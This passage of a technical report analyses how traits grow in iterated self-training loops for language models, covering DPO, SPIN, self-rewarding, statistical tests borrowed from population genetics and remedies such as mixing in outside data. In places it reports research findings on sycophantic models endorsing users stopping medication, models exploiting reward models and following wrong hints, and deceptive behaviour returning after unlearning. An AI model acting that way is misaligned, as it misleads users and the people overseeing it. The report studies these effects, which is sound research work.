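This dependence on small samples is expected under drift. If half of a model's answers show a trait and each round faithfully copies 30 independent answers, chance alone gives the trait's frequency a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points after four rounds. With 1,000 answers, the standard deviation is about 3 points. The comparison is rough because the scores were graded rather than yes-or-no, but chance alone could explain the rises of 15 points in some of the smallest runs.

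### The failed replications

Roe and colleagues then repeated the supervised settings in which a trait had grown. They did this once with the same seed model but new random seeds for everything after it, and once with a newly trained seed model:

| Trait | Same seed model | New seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss (two learning-rate schedules) | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
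| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness (two kinds of starting weights) | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Some failures were to be expected, because the researchers chose these settings for their unusual results. The lucky trait never grew again, which fits drift well. Hopelessness does not fit, since it grew in most of the runs that shared a seed model. A repeatable rise without a judge points to learner bias. That bias seems to have led one model to get stuck repeating "I'm sorry", a pattern that is easy to copy and scores highly for hopelessness.

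The near-total failure with new seed models is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the retrained seed models barely had the trait, so later rounds had little to amplify. For hopelessness, only two more seed examples (16 instead of 14) raised the seed model from the 5% threshold for showing the trait to the 40% threshold.

### Continual and reinitialised DPO

Roe and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four of the traits for DPO. The first round took its chosen answers from a dataset that displayed the trait and its rejected answers from the original model. Later rounds took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original. The reference model was always the one the round started from.

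With continual training, traits reliably grew. Lucky and bliss grew a lot, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. The lucky trait grew in every run in the main sweep with 80 or more pairs per round, at $\beta$ values from 0.025 to 0.4. Some runs reached an extreme form of the trait and stayed there.

When each round restarted from the original weights, the growth almost disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, and even then the score stopped rising after the second round.

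Carrying the weights forward is not enough by itself to cause amplification. When the researchers trained a model continually on its own documents, without rejected answers, they found no significant amplification. The DPO runs carried the weights forward and also repeated a comparison that favoured the newer model.

The newer model's answer won every comparison automatically, even if it was absurd, so the experiment tests a constant push in one direction rather than the behaviour of a real judge. The researchers acknowledge that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. A real judge might also have ignored luck and bliss from the start. The results show that repeated DPO can carry a trait to an extreme if something keeps pushing in the same direction, but they don't show how often real preferences do that.

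Amplification usually reduced coherence somewhat. In one supervised run, the model reached nearly the maximum score for luckiness by writing mostly lucky emojis. Continual DPO reduced coherence less, and GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores generally stayed high, although the average sentence in one example had become very short by the fourth round. The model's word choice also became less predictable as the lucky trait grew, so the trait was not growing merely because the model repeated a few stock answers. Word choice narrowed only in the three runs that lost much of their coherence, all of which used a small $\beta$ and at least 120 pairs per round.

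The loss of coherence would be an unreliable shield against amplification, although Roe and colleagues call it a natural one. Their sycophantic models became repetitive but remained fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. A developer who checked only for broken text could easily miss the sycophancy.

### What ideal DPO would have done

The preference implied by these pairs can be calculated exactly. The latest model gives two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, probabilities $\pi_t(a)$ and $\pi_t(b)$, and the original model gives them $\pi_0(a)$ and $\pi_0(b)$. Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occur in proportion to $\pi_t(a)\,\pi_0(b)$, and the reverse pairs in proportion to $\pi_t(b)\,\pi_0(a)$. A Bradley–Terry judge would label pairs in the same proportions if its score for an answer $y$ were $\ln[\pi_t(y)/\pi_0(y)]$. The data therefore look as if a judge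 had favored answers that became more common since the start of training.

Putting that score into the ideal DPO update gives

$$
\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]^{1/\beta}
$$

Now let $d_t$ be the trait's log-odds in the latest model minus its log-odds in the original. In continual training the reference is the latest model, and in reinitialised training it is the original, so

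$$
d_{t+1} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)d_t \quad\text{(continual)}, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,d_t \quad\text{(reinitialised)}
$$

This derivation is this report's own, but it follows the same steps as a theorem about a related method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It assumes unlimited pairs, training that reaches the optimum, and a model that can adjust the probability of each answer freely. It also assumes that the probabilities of all answers with the trait have changed by the same factor, and that the same is true among answers without it.

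For any $\beta$ below 1, both kinds of training should amplify the trait. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factors are 11 and 10, so reinitialising would hardly slow it. Even at 0.4, the largest value in the experiment, a trait that begins at 5% in the original model and 6% in the seed model would soon take over:

| Rounds after the seed model | Continual | Reinitialised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 9% | 8% |
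| 2 | 36% | 15% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 52% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Real reinitialised training did almost nothing of the kind, so at least one of the assumptions must fail badly.

### Rounds that stop far short of the optimum

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that training reaches the optimum. A typical round made one pass through 40 to 160 pairs in batches of two. This gave only 20 to 80 updates, at a peak learning rate one fifteenth of that in the supervised runs.

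The first round also gives direct evidence. Its chosen answers came from a dataset full of the trait, and an ideal round with $\beta$ below 1 would have made the model show the trait even more than the dataset did. But scores in the early rounds stayed very close to the original model's.

To account for early stopping, suppose that a round moves the trait's log-odds away from its reference by $g$ times the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The ideal value of $g$ is $1/\beta$, but it could be much lower in practice. Continual training multiplies the departure by $1+g$, and reinitialised training multiplies it by $g$. Continual training therefore amplifies the trait for any positive $g$, while reinitialised training does so only if $g$ is above 1.

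For example, suppose $g$ is 0.3 and the trait's rate is 5% in the original model and 10% in the seed model. Five continual rounds raise the rate to 46%. With reinitialised rounds, it instead falls from 10% to about 6% after one round and to practically 5% after five.

This explains the main contrast but not the result of another experiment by Roe and colleagues. They kept continual training but took the rejected answers from the model two versions back instead of the original model, and the lucky trait again grew reliably. If $g$ were constant, each round's change in this setup would be $g$ times the previous one. With $g$ at 0.3, the trait's total movement could not exceed 1.43 times its first step. The sustained growth suggests that $g$ is about 1 or more, but the reinitialised runs suggest that it is no higher than 1.

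Both results make sense if each round moves the trait by a roughly fixed amount $h$, whatever the size of the gap. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales small updates, so a weak but consistent signal can move the weights about as far as a strong one. Continual training then raises the log-odds by a total of $h$ after one round, $2h$ after two, and so on, with either source of rejected answers. Reinitialised training takes the same step from the same starting point every round, so its total stays at $h$.

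A fixed step could also explain the one exception among the reinitialised runs. The first round used 100 pairs, and Roe and colleagues tested later rounds with as many as 600. A round with more pairs should produce a larger step, so the trait would rise once, in the second round, and then stay level.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and one result counts against it. Raising the learning rate in reinitialised training should have lengthened the step, but it produced minimal amplification and mostly incoherent models at the highest rates. Other differences between the chosen and rejected answers, such as sentence length and chance patterns in a sample of 40 pairs, may also compete with the trait.

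Training longer on the same pairs might not bring a model to the ideal result either. A long answer usually appears only once in a dataset, so it is always chosen or always rejected. The loss can therefore keep falling as the model separates those answers beyond the ratio in the formula.

### Separating the start from the reference

Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference together, so their comparison can't show which one mattered. A third loop could separate the two by starting each round from the latest weights but keeping the original model as the reference. With ideal DPO, this loop would give the same result as reinitialised training. In practice, the starting weights would be responsible if the trait grew as it did in continual training, and the reference would be responsible if the trait levelled off early.

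A reinforcement learning experiment gives some evidence about the starting weights. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds. Each round collected new preference labels, fitted a new reward model to them and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In place of people, a much larger "gold" reward model supplied the labels and measured whether the answers had really improved.

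Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust choice. Models that continued from the previous round's weights learned to exploit the reward model in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while restarted models that combined preference data the same way improved every round.

The reference probably had little to do with this. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so even a very large KL divergence of 200 would have lowered a model's reward by only 0.02 points. Wolf and colleagues note, however, that restarting limits what further optimisation could gain, since each round has to repeat the progress of earlier ones.

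### Which pairs keep the push alive

Whether a trait continues to spread also depends on where the two answers in each pair come from:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | When the push on a trait ends |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Original model | When both models show the trait equally often |
| Latest model | An earlier version | When the two versions show it equally often |
| Latest model, picked by a judge | Latest model | When the judge stops favouring it, or nearly all answers have it |
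| A fixed dataset | Latest model | When the model shows it as often as the dataset |

The difference is greatest near fixation. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 5% of answers and the latest model in 99.9%. If the latest model writes both answers, only about one pair in 500 has the trait in just one answer, and a round of 160 pairs will usually have no such pair. If the original model writes the rejected answers, about 152 of the 160 pairs have the trait in only the chosen answer. Training on these pairs therefore keeps rewarding the trait long after it has taken over. The same could happen in Wang and colleagues' remedy for stalled self-rewarding, which also uses old rejected answers.

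When the latest model writes both answers and the preferred one is chosen at random, training adds noise but doesn't push the model in any consistent direction. Having a judge choose the preferred answer restores that push. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the judge was a fixed external reward model, and each round used the latest model as both starting point and reference. The average answer grew from 1,376 characters in the original model to about 5,600 after three rounds, and the longer answers contained meaningless repetition. The final model won 57.6% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, but only 45.5% after adjustment for length.

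Length has no natural maximum, unlike the share of answers with a compliment, so this push can continue for longer. The judge was frozen, so the growth didn't depend on the judge changing along with the model.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues stopped the growth in length by adding a length penalty to the loss from the second round on. The penalty subtracts 0.02 from the chosen answer's advantage $D$ for every token by which it is longer than the rejected answer. The average length after each of the three rounds was 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate reached 50.5%. Resetting the reference did not make answers keep getting longer once the pairs no longer favored length.

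A model trained with DPO can also judge answers itself, using its implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this reward to label new pairs for further rounds. Apart from a constant factor, the reward has the same form as the score implied by Roe and colleagues' pairs, so it too can favour whatever earlier training made more common. Chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. With a length penalty in the reward, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

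### SPIN: a push with a fixed target

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues, reverses the roles in Roe and colleagues' pairs. The latest model writes the rejected answers, and the chosen ones come from a fixed dataset. Each round starts from the latest model and also uses it as the reference. Suppose 5% of the dataset's answers contain compliments. The pairs then train the model to give fewer compliments if 20% of its own answers contain them, and more if only 1% do.

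In the theorem by Chen, Deng and colleagues, the ideal new model is proportional to $\pi_t\,(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Each round therefore multiplies the gap in log-odds between the model and the dataset by $1-1/\beta$, and the model doesn't change if it already matches the dataset.

But a stopping point doesn't guarantee that the loop will reach it. The gap shrinks only if $\beta$ is above 0.5, and the first three rounds of the experiment used 0.1, which would multiply the gap by −9 each round. Ideal training would take the model from 20% compliments to fewer than one in ten million in one round, then to nearly 100% in the next. If real rounds close only part of the gap, as the short rounds in Roe and colleagues' experiment suggest, they can approach the target without overshooting.

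The published results show no such swings, although a particular trait could swing without affecting benchmark scores. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2 over four rounds. Chen, Deng and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ to 5 for the last one, which may explain part of the slowdown.

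SPIN can still spread an unwanted trait if the dataset contains it. The answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so the loop would push the new model toward those models' traits and keep it there.

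## Telling selection from chance in finished runs

Suppose a developer measured a trait before a loop began and after each of four rounds, and found it in 20%, 26%, 33%, 41% and 50% of answers. The judge may have favoured the trait, the model may have learned it more readily than the alternatives, or random changes may have happened to go in the same direction. A statistical test of the curve can provide evidence against chance, but it can't distinguish the judge's preference from the model's readiness to learn the trait. To distinguish them, the developer needs either the stored record of the judge's choices or further runs of the loop with one thing changed.

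### Testing the stored choices

A developer who kept each round's pool of answers and the judge's choices can run the first check without any more training. They calculate the selection differential for a round, then recalculate it a few thousand times with the judge's choices replaced by random ones, keeping the same number of answers for each prompt. The p-value is the share of these random differentials that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

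A small p-value means the judge favoured the trait or something that accompanies it. It doesn't show that training passed the preference on, or that nothing else changed the trait.

### Running the loop again

Changing the random seed is the most informative first step. Over many runs, the average change in a trait's frequency is zero under drift, while selection and learner bias both shift it. Comparing that average with its standard error is safer than counting rises and falls, because a rare trait falls more often than it rises even under pure drift. For example, if 5% of answers show a trait and the next model copies 20 answers picked at random, the trait's share drops to zero 36% of the time and rises 26% of the time. The average change is still zero because the rises are larger than the falls.

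Pooling runs can hide what happened in each. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), three copies of a small model trained on tasks they had written themselves, and their pooled scores on an 889-question exam rose significantly at each of three steps. This can happen when different copies improve at different steps. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with four new lineages and counted a lineage as successful only if it improved at all three steps.

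The starting model should also be retrained with new seeds. Hopelessness grew in most of Roe and colleagues' reruns from one starting model but in none from retrained ones, so the first result alone would have suggested a general tendency. Comparing different starting models can also reveal learner bias. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, with no change to their weights. Three runs of the same model ended with more similar value words than runs of different models did (average overlap of 0.59 against 0.48), and shuffling the model labels almost never produced a gap that large.

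Drift is not the only possible explanation when runs go different ways. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, rewarded a small model for correct answers to four-option arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. When the hints were right 75% of the time, two of three seeds ended up following almost every hint, including wrong ones, and the third did not. When the hints were right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, no seed ended up doing this. The reward evidently made hint-following possible, and chance events early in training probably decided whether a model learned to follow hints or to do arithmetic. In the value dynamics experiment, the direction of some runs also depended on the seed.

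The developer can next vary the number of training examples. Under drift, using four times as many independent examples should halve the standard deviation of the change across runs. Selection moves the average by about the same amount at either size, while learner bias usually weakens with more data. The developer should keep the number of training updates constant, or the larger dataset will also mean more training.

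Scatter is hard to measure, so the number of examples should change by a large factor. With ten runs at each size, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a halved standard deviation only about 63% of the time. Using sixteen times as many examples should cut the standard deviation to a quarter, and the same test would detect that drop about 99% of the time. If the scatter doesn't shrink, it probably comes from something other than the sample of answers, such as the order of training examples.

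It also helps to track traits that should not affect the judge's choices, such as which of two equivalent spellings a response uses. The developer can check that a trait has no effect by giving the judge pairs that differ only in the spelling. Soubki and colleagues used a version of this control in a second experiment, on arithmetic word problems. They tracked 15 features of the model's internal activations: five that initially correlated with high reward, five that correlated with low reward and five controls with almost no correlation. Over 20 training steps, the first group generally rose and the second generally fell, while the controls stayed close to their starting levels apart from some temporary changes.

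### Shuffling the judge

To find out whether the judge is responsible, the developer runs the random-selection baseline described earlier, shuffling the judge's choices in every round. In DPO, a coin toss decides which answer in each pair counts as chosen. The prompts, filters and training settings stay the same. If the trait rises by an average of 12 percentage points with the judge's choices and 4 with random ones, the judge's choices account for about 8 of the 12 points.

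A partial shuffle can test whether a trait spreads because of its association with length. Shuffling choices only between answers of similar length keeps the judge's preference for length and removes most of its other preferences. If the trait still spreads, its association with length is probably the reason.

For DPO, a comparison with random labels may not separate the judge's preference from a bias in the learner. Random labels contradict each other, so the model may learn little from them, and any tendency of DPO to exaggerate what it learns would disappear along with the judge's preference. The developer can check for this by reversing every label instead. An effect of the judge's preference should then change direction, while a learner bias should not. The result can be clear, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, where the winning persona switched from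 Alice to Bob when the rewarded questions switched.

| Change to the loop | If drift moved the trait | If the judge selected it | If learner bias moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Changes average about zero | The average change is usually in one direction | The average change is in one direction |
| More examples per round | Scatter between runs shrinks | The average change stays about the same | The average change often shrinks |
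| Traits the judge ignores | They move about as much | They move less, unless they accompany the trait | They may move too |
| Shuffled choices | The scatter remains | The directional change disappears | The directional change remains |

In most loops, more than one of these forces acts, so the results will usually be a matter of degree.

### The frequency increment test

When only the curve is available, the frequency increment test (FIT) from population genetics can check it for a consistent direction. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013) proposed the test in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* for populations of unknown size, where a large change could mean either strong selection or strong drift in a small population. The test distinguishes the two by checking whether the changes are consistent, using their scatter to measure chance.

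Let $p_i$ be the trait's frequency at time $t_i$. The test rescales each change by the amount of drift expected at that frequency:

$$
Y_i = \frac{p_i - p_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2\,p_{i-1}(1-p_{i-1})(t_i-t_{i-1})}}
$$

Under drift, the rescaled changes are approximately normal with a mean of zero and equal variances. An ordinary t-test then compares their mean $\bar Y$ with zero:

$$
t = \frac{\bar Y}{\sqrt{S_Y^2/L}}
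$$

Here $L$ is the number of changes, $S_Y^2$ is their sample variance, and $t$ has $L-1$ degrees of freedom. The 2 in the first formula comes from a slightly different model of random copying, and it cancels in $t$.

For the series 0.20, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41, 0.50, the first rescaled change is $0.06/\sqrt{2\times0.2\times0.8}$, or 0.106. The other three are 0.113, 0.120 and 0.129. Their mean is 0.117 and their standard deviation is 0.010, so $t$ is about 23 on 3 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.0002, so drift is a very poor explanation.

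Real data would rarely look this smooth. Scatter this small implies an effective population size of about 5,000, and measuring the trait on 200 answers per round would by itself add an error of about 3 percentage points to each value. The rougher series 0.20, 0.31, 0.29, 0.44, 0.50 has the same endpoints but gives a $t$ of only 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.13.

The test has little power on short series. It needs at least three measurements, and with only three, $t$ must exceed 12.7 for significance at the 5% level. With a starting measurement and three rounds, the threshold is 4.3. If the true average change is as large as the standard deviation of the changes, the test detects it about 18% of the time after three rounds, 40% after five and 80% after ten. A non-significant result after three rounds is therefore almost no evidence for drift.

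Very strong selection is also hard to detect. Feder and colleagues' simulations show that the test loses power when a trait reaches fixation between measurements, because later measurements carry no information. A push that fades has a similar effect. The four shrinking increases in answer length in Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding loop give a $t$ of 2.5, short of the required 3.2, although every change was a rise. (Length isn't a frequency, so this calculation uses the plain changes.)

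When the trait moves fast, replicate runs help more than a longer series of measurements from one run. Feder and colleagues pooled changes across repeated assays of yeast populations that had only two measurements each. A developer could likewise run one round ten times and test the ten changes together, with 9 degrees of freedom. If all ten runs start from the same model, the result applies only to that model.

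A significant result means that something pushed the trait in one direction, but this could be the learner's bias or the judge. Blythe argues that a null model can include processes other than random copying, such as mutation, as long as it remains simple enough to reject. The shuffled loop is such a null model for self-preference training because it includes both drift and the learner's bias. Testing the differences between judged and shuffled runs, instead of the judged runs alone, accounts for both, so a significant result then leaves the judge's choices as the explanation.

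### What happened when linguists used the test

In 2017, Newberry and colleagues applied the FIT to changes in English, including the competition between regular and irregular past tenses such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They followed 36 verbs through 200 years of American texts. The test rejected drift for six of them, and they concluded that chance plays a larger part in language change than linguists had recognized.

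In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018), Karjus, Kirby and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the years into periods. Most groupings gave significant results for three to seven verbs, which supports the broad conclusion, but the verbs often differed. "Sneak" was significant in nearly all the groupings with equal amounts of text per period, but in none with periods of equal length. About 37% of the series also failed a check for normally distributed changes.

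The original grouping could also hide a fast change. For "burn", 86% of past tenses were already regular in the first period, so little change remained to detect. Grouping the data by decade shows the regular share rising from 36% to 62% and then 82%, which looks much more like selection.

A training loop already runs in rounds, so nobody has to divide the series into periods. The developer still chooses which checkpoints to measure and where the series starts and stops, and those choices can also change the verdict. Frerebeau's *fit {kairos}*, which implements the test in the R programming language, can slide a window along a series to look for episodes of selection. This is useful for exploration, but searching many windows will produce some false positives.

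In *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on simulated histories with and without selection. Its results depended less on how the data were grouped, and it doesn't assume that changes are normally distributed. But its only categories are selection and drift, so it would probably classify learner bias as selection. To use this approach on a training loop, a developer would have to add a category for learner bias and simulate series as short and noisy as the real ones.

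### Adaptation and wandering in self-replicating models

Selected and unselected traits can behave very differently in the same kind of system. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny models that write out a "genome", a string of code and other text used to train the next model. Mutations are errors made in writing the string. He gave different lineages different extra content and followed each for at least a hundred steps.

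One lineage carried a controller, coded as 64 letters, for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. At each step, the model wrote 20 offspring genomes, and the lineage continued from the best-scoring one that could reproduce. The score rose from 0.475, about what a random controller gets, to 0.8 by step 8 and a perfect 1.0 by step 107, an increase that chance does not plausibly explain.

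Other lineages carried content whose quality didn't affect which offspring continued. A short story lost its title and parts of its words over 300 steps. In a lineage carrying 100 facts, 26 of the lines mutated, and the model ended up answering 84 of the 100 questions instead of all of them.

These losses fit drift and mutation, but they are weaker evidence than the controller's success. Each result comes from a single lineage. Two deletions also cut the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and that lineage was under selection for using fewer resources to copy, so the story's length was not neutral, though its wording may have been.

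The measurements have a built-in direction as well. Hintze tracked how far the story's meaning had moved from the original. That distance starts at zero, so random changes can only raise it from there. Likewise, a model that starts by answering every question can only get worse. The same problem arises when a developer measures a language model's distance from its original version, because random drift would also produce a steady rise.

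The resources needed for copying are a better comparison because they could increase or decrease. They fell more than 20,000-fold in the story's lineage, where needing fewer was an advantage, but doubled at the second step in the controller's lineage, where the amount didn't matter.

### Ways to be misled

An error in the trait scorer can look like a change in the model, though random error mostly hides real effects. In Feder and colleagues' simulations, the test's p-values were accurate with samples of 500 per time point, but with 100 or fewer they were too high and the test lost power. Roe and colleagues set their threshold for amplification partly to exceed the noise in their scoring.

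Bias is worse if it changes between rounds. A scorer that finds compliments more easily in long answers will show a rise in compliments whenever answers get longer. Karjus and colleagues found a similar artefact in the verb "tell". The irregular form had almost no competition, and its apparent fluctuations came from a correction for zero counts combined with changes in the verb's overall frequency. To guard against this, a developer can mix the answers from all rounds, hide which round each came from, and score them with one fixed scorer. People should also check a sample from the first and last rounds.

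A striking result from a single run may be due to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves that the best-scoring of several noisy candidates is, on average, worse than its score suggests. If ten runs have the same true trait level and each measurement has an error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Measuring that run again on fresh prompts removes the exaggeration, but only new runs can show whether the trait would rise again. Those runs should also use a new seed in each round. *Break Step* (2026) reports that recursive training "resonates" with replayed sampling noise, which suggests that when a seed is reused, the same random error can accumulate over the rounds instead of averaging out.

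When two traits are correlated, selection on one can look like selection on the other. The FIT can't distinguish selection on a gene from selection on another gene that is always inherited with it, and it can't distinguish selection for praise from selection for long answers if the two occur together. The Price equation doesn't automatically solve this problem. Soubki and colleagues predicted each change in a trait from the trait's covariance with how much an update had raised or lowered the probability of each answer, and the predictions closely matched the measured changes. But those changes in probability reflect everything training did, including accidents and learner bias. The match confirms that the accounting works, but evidence of the reward's role has to come from comparisons such as the one between accurate and inaccurate hints.

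The effective population size can also change between rounds, though the FIT assumes it is constant. If most rounds use 4,000 independent examples and one uses 40, chance alone makes changes in the small round about ten times as large. The effective size can shrink even when the number of examples doesn't, because answers to the same prompt become more alike. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, corrects for this with reference genes that are independent of the one under test. In a loop, traits the judge ignores could serve as the reference. If their typical change doubles in one round, the effective population size has probably fallen to about a quarter. Traits that share a model's weights are never fully independent, so ten of them carry less information than ten separate genes.

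### Controls in the published loops

Few experiments on these loops were designed to separate drift, selection and learner bias, so their controls are uneven. In the table, a dash marks a control with no known result.

| Experiment | New seeds | Number of examples varied | Traits the judge should ignore | Random or shuffled choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised copying | Yes, with old and new seed models | Yes | — | Not needed, as there is no judge |
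| Roe and colleagues, iterated DPO | Partly: growth across many settings | Yes | — | — |
| Guo and colleagues, copying with filters | Yes, five | Slightly: 50,000 or 35,000 | — | Yes, a random 70% |
| Yuan and colleagues, self-rewarding | Partly: others repeated it with another model | — | — | — |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | — | — | — | Partly: a changed rule for choosing pairs |
| Value dynamics experiment | Yes | — | — | Partly: a judge replaced by an opposing rule |
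| Soubki and colleagues, reward for correct answers | Yes, three | — | Yes | Partly: hints of different accuracy |
| Hintze, self-replicating models | — | — | Yes | — |

Guo and colleagues' random filter was the closest test to using a shuffled judge, but the model being trained there didn't judge its own work. For self-rewarding models, the best substitute for a shuffled judge is the length-control test in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which doesn't show how much longer answers would have become with random pairs.

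A short experiment could supply that missing control. A developer could run one round of self-rewarding five times with the model's own verdicts and five times with coin tosses, using a new seed for each run. If the two groups' true averages differed by two standard deviations, a t-test would detect the difference about 79% of the time.

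## Changing a loop and reversing a trait that has spread

A developer who finds that a judge is spreading an unwanted trait may still want the judge's other effects. The developer can then keep the judge and counter the trait through migration, by mixing in answers from outside the loop. Equations from population genetics give the amount of migration needed to counter selection of a given strength.

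### How much outside data holds a trait down

Suppose the judge's choices multiply the trait's odds by $w$ in each round. A fraction $m$ of the training data comes from an outside source, where a share $p_0$ of answers have the trait. If the model copies its data faithfully, the trait's share goes from $p$ to

$$
p' = (1-m)\,\frac{wp}{1+(w-1)p} + m\,p_0
$$

The fraction containing $w$ is the trait's share of the answers the judge keeps. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) gives an equation of the same form for an island that receives migrants from a continent every generation.

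Let $w$ be 2.72, the value one round of ideal DPO produces when $D/\beta = 1$, and let 5% of the outside answers have the trait. Without outside data, the trait goes to fixation. With $m = 0.2$, it settles near 70%. In each later round, the judge raises it to about 86% among the kept answers, and mixing four parts of those with one part outside answers brings it back to 70%. With $m = 0.7$, it settles near 11%. The judge then raises it to 25% each round, and mixing brings it back to 11%.

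Any steady source in which some answers lack the trait prevents complete fixation, but eliminating the trait takes much more. Suppose the source never shows it, so $p_0 = 0$. While the trait is rare, the denominator is close to 1, and each round multiplies the trait's share by about $(1-m)w$. The trait dies out if that product is below 1, which means that $m$ must exceed

$$
1 - \frac{1}{w}
$$

This threshold is 63% for a $w$ of 2.72, but only 9% for a weak preference with a $w$ of 1.1. The table shows where the trait settles when $w$ is 2.72:

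| Outside share | Source at 5%, added after judging | Source at 5%, judged with the rest | Source at 0%, added after judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 86% | 68% |
| 40% | 42% | 66% | 37% |
| 60% | 18% | 37% | 5% |
| 70% | 11% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 6% | 15% | 0% |

The third column applies when the outside answers go into the pool instead of straight into the training data. The judge then discards many of them for lacking the trait, so the same amount of outside data has less effect.

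It takes far less to offset drift. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that one migrant per generation is enough to stop populations from drifting apart, whatever their size.

Research on model collapse has found similar thresholds. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected real data, above which collapse does not occur. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies the setup closest to a loop with a judge. It proves that a loop trained only on selected outputs loses its variance, while one that also receives real data in each round can remain stable and still gain reward. Migration therefore doesn't have to cancel all of the judge's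 useful effects.

Adding outside data can make the loop pointless, though. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), models trained on repeated mixtures of real and synthetic data did worse than models trained on the real portion alone. A developer who needs 63% outside data to suppress one habit should check whether training on the model's own answers still helps.

### Why fixation is less final in a model

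A model that opens every answer with a compliment can usually still leave it out if asked, whereas a gene pool that has lost an allele can regain it only through mutation or migration. OpenAI relied on this ability to curb its models' mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the habit, so staff added an instruction against creature words to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This changed what users saw but not the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

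Whether the old behaviour can be recovered depends on how much training follows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more training steps, and the models could still use them to interpret text.

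The two kinds of forgetting have different causes. A consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour over a time inversely proportional to the learning rate. The representations decay because random variation between batches slowly moves the weights, over a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time the behaviour takes to be suppressed and quadruple the time the representations take to decay. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this decay.

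Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. If French text returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered the language at once, but after that it relearned French much less easily. So a habit that has just reached fixation is probably easy to reverse. Many further rounds of continual training could make the alternatives hard to bring back, even if the trait's measured frequency stays at 100% throughout.

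Hidden persistence also makes a trait harder for a developer to remove. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples restores deceptive behaviour that had been removed. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on number sequences that the previous one had written. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%.

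Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations still leaned toward the owl direction on every test prompt. Adding one such model's shift in activations to the untreated base model made owls appear in its answers. A zero in a behavioural test is therefore weak evidence that a trait has gone. The decay rates may not be typical, since Vo and colleagues picked two of the three lineages because more of the data from those two passed the filter.

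### Reversing a learned preference

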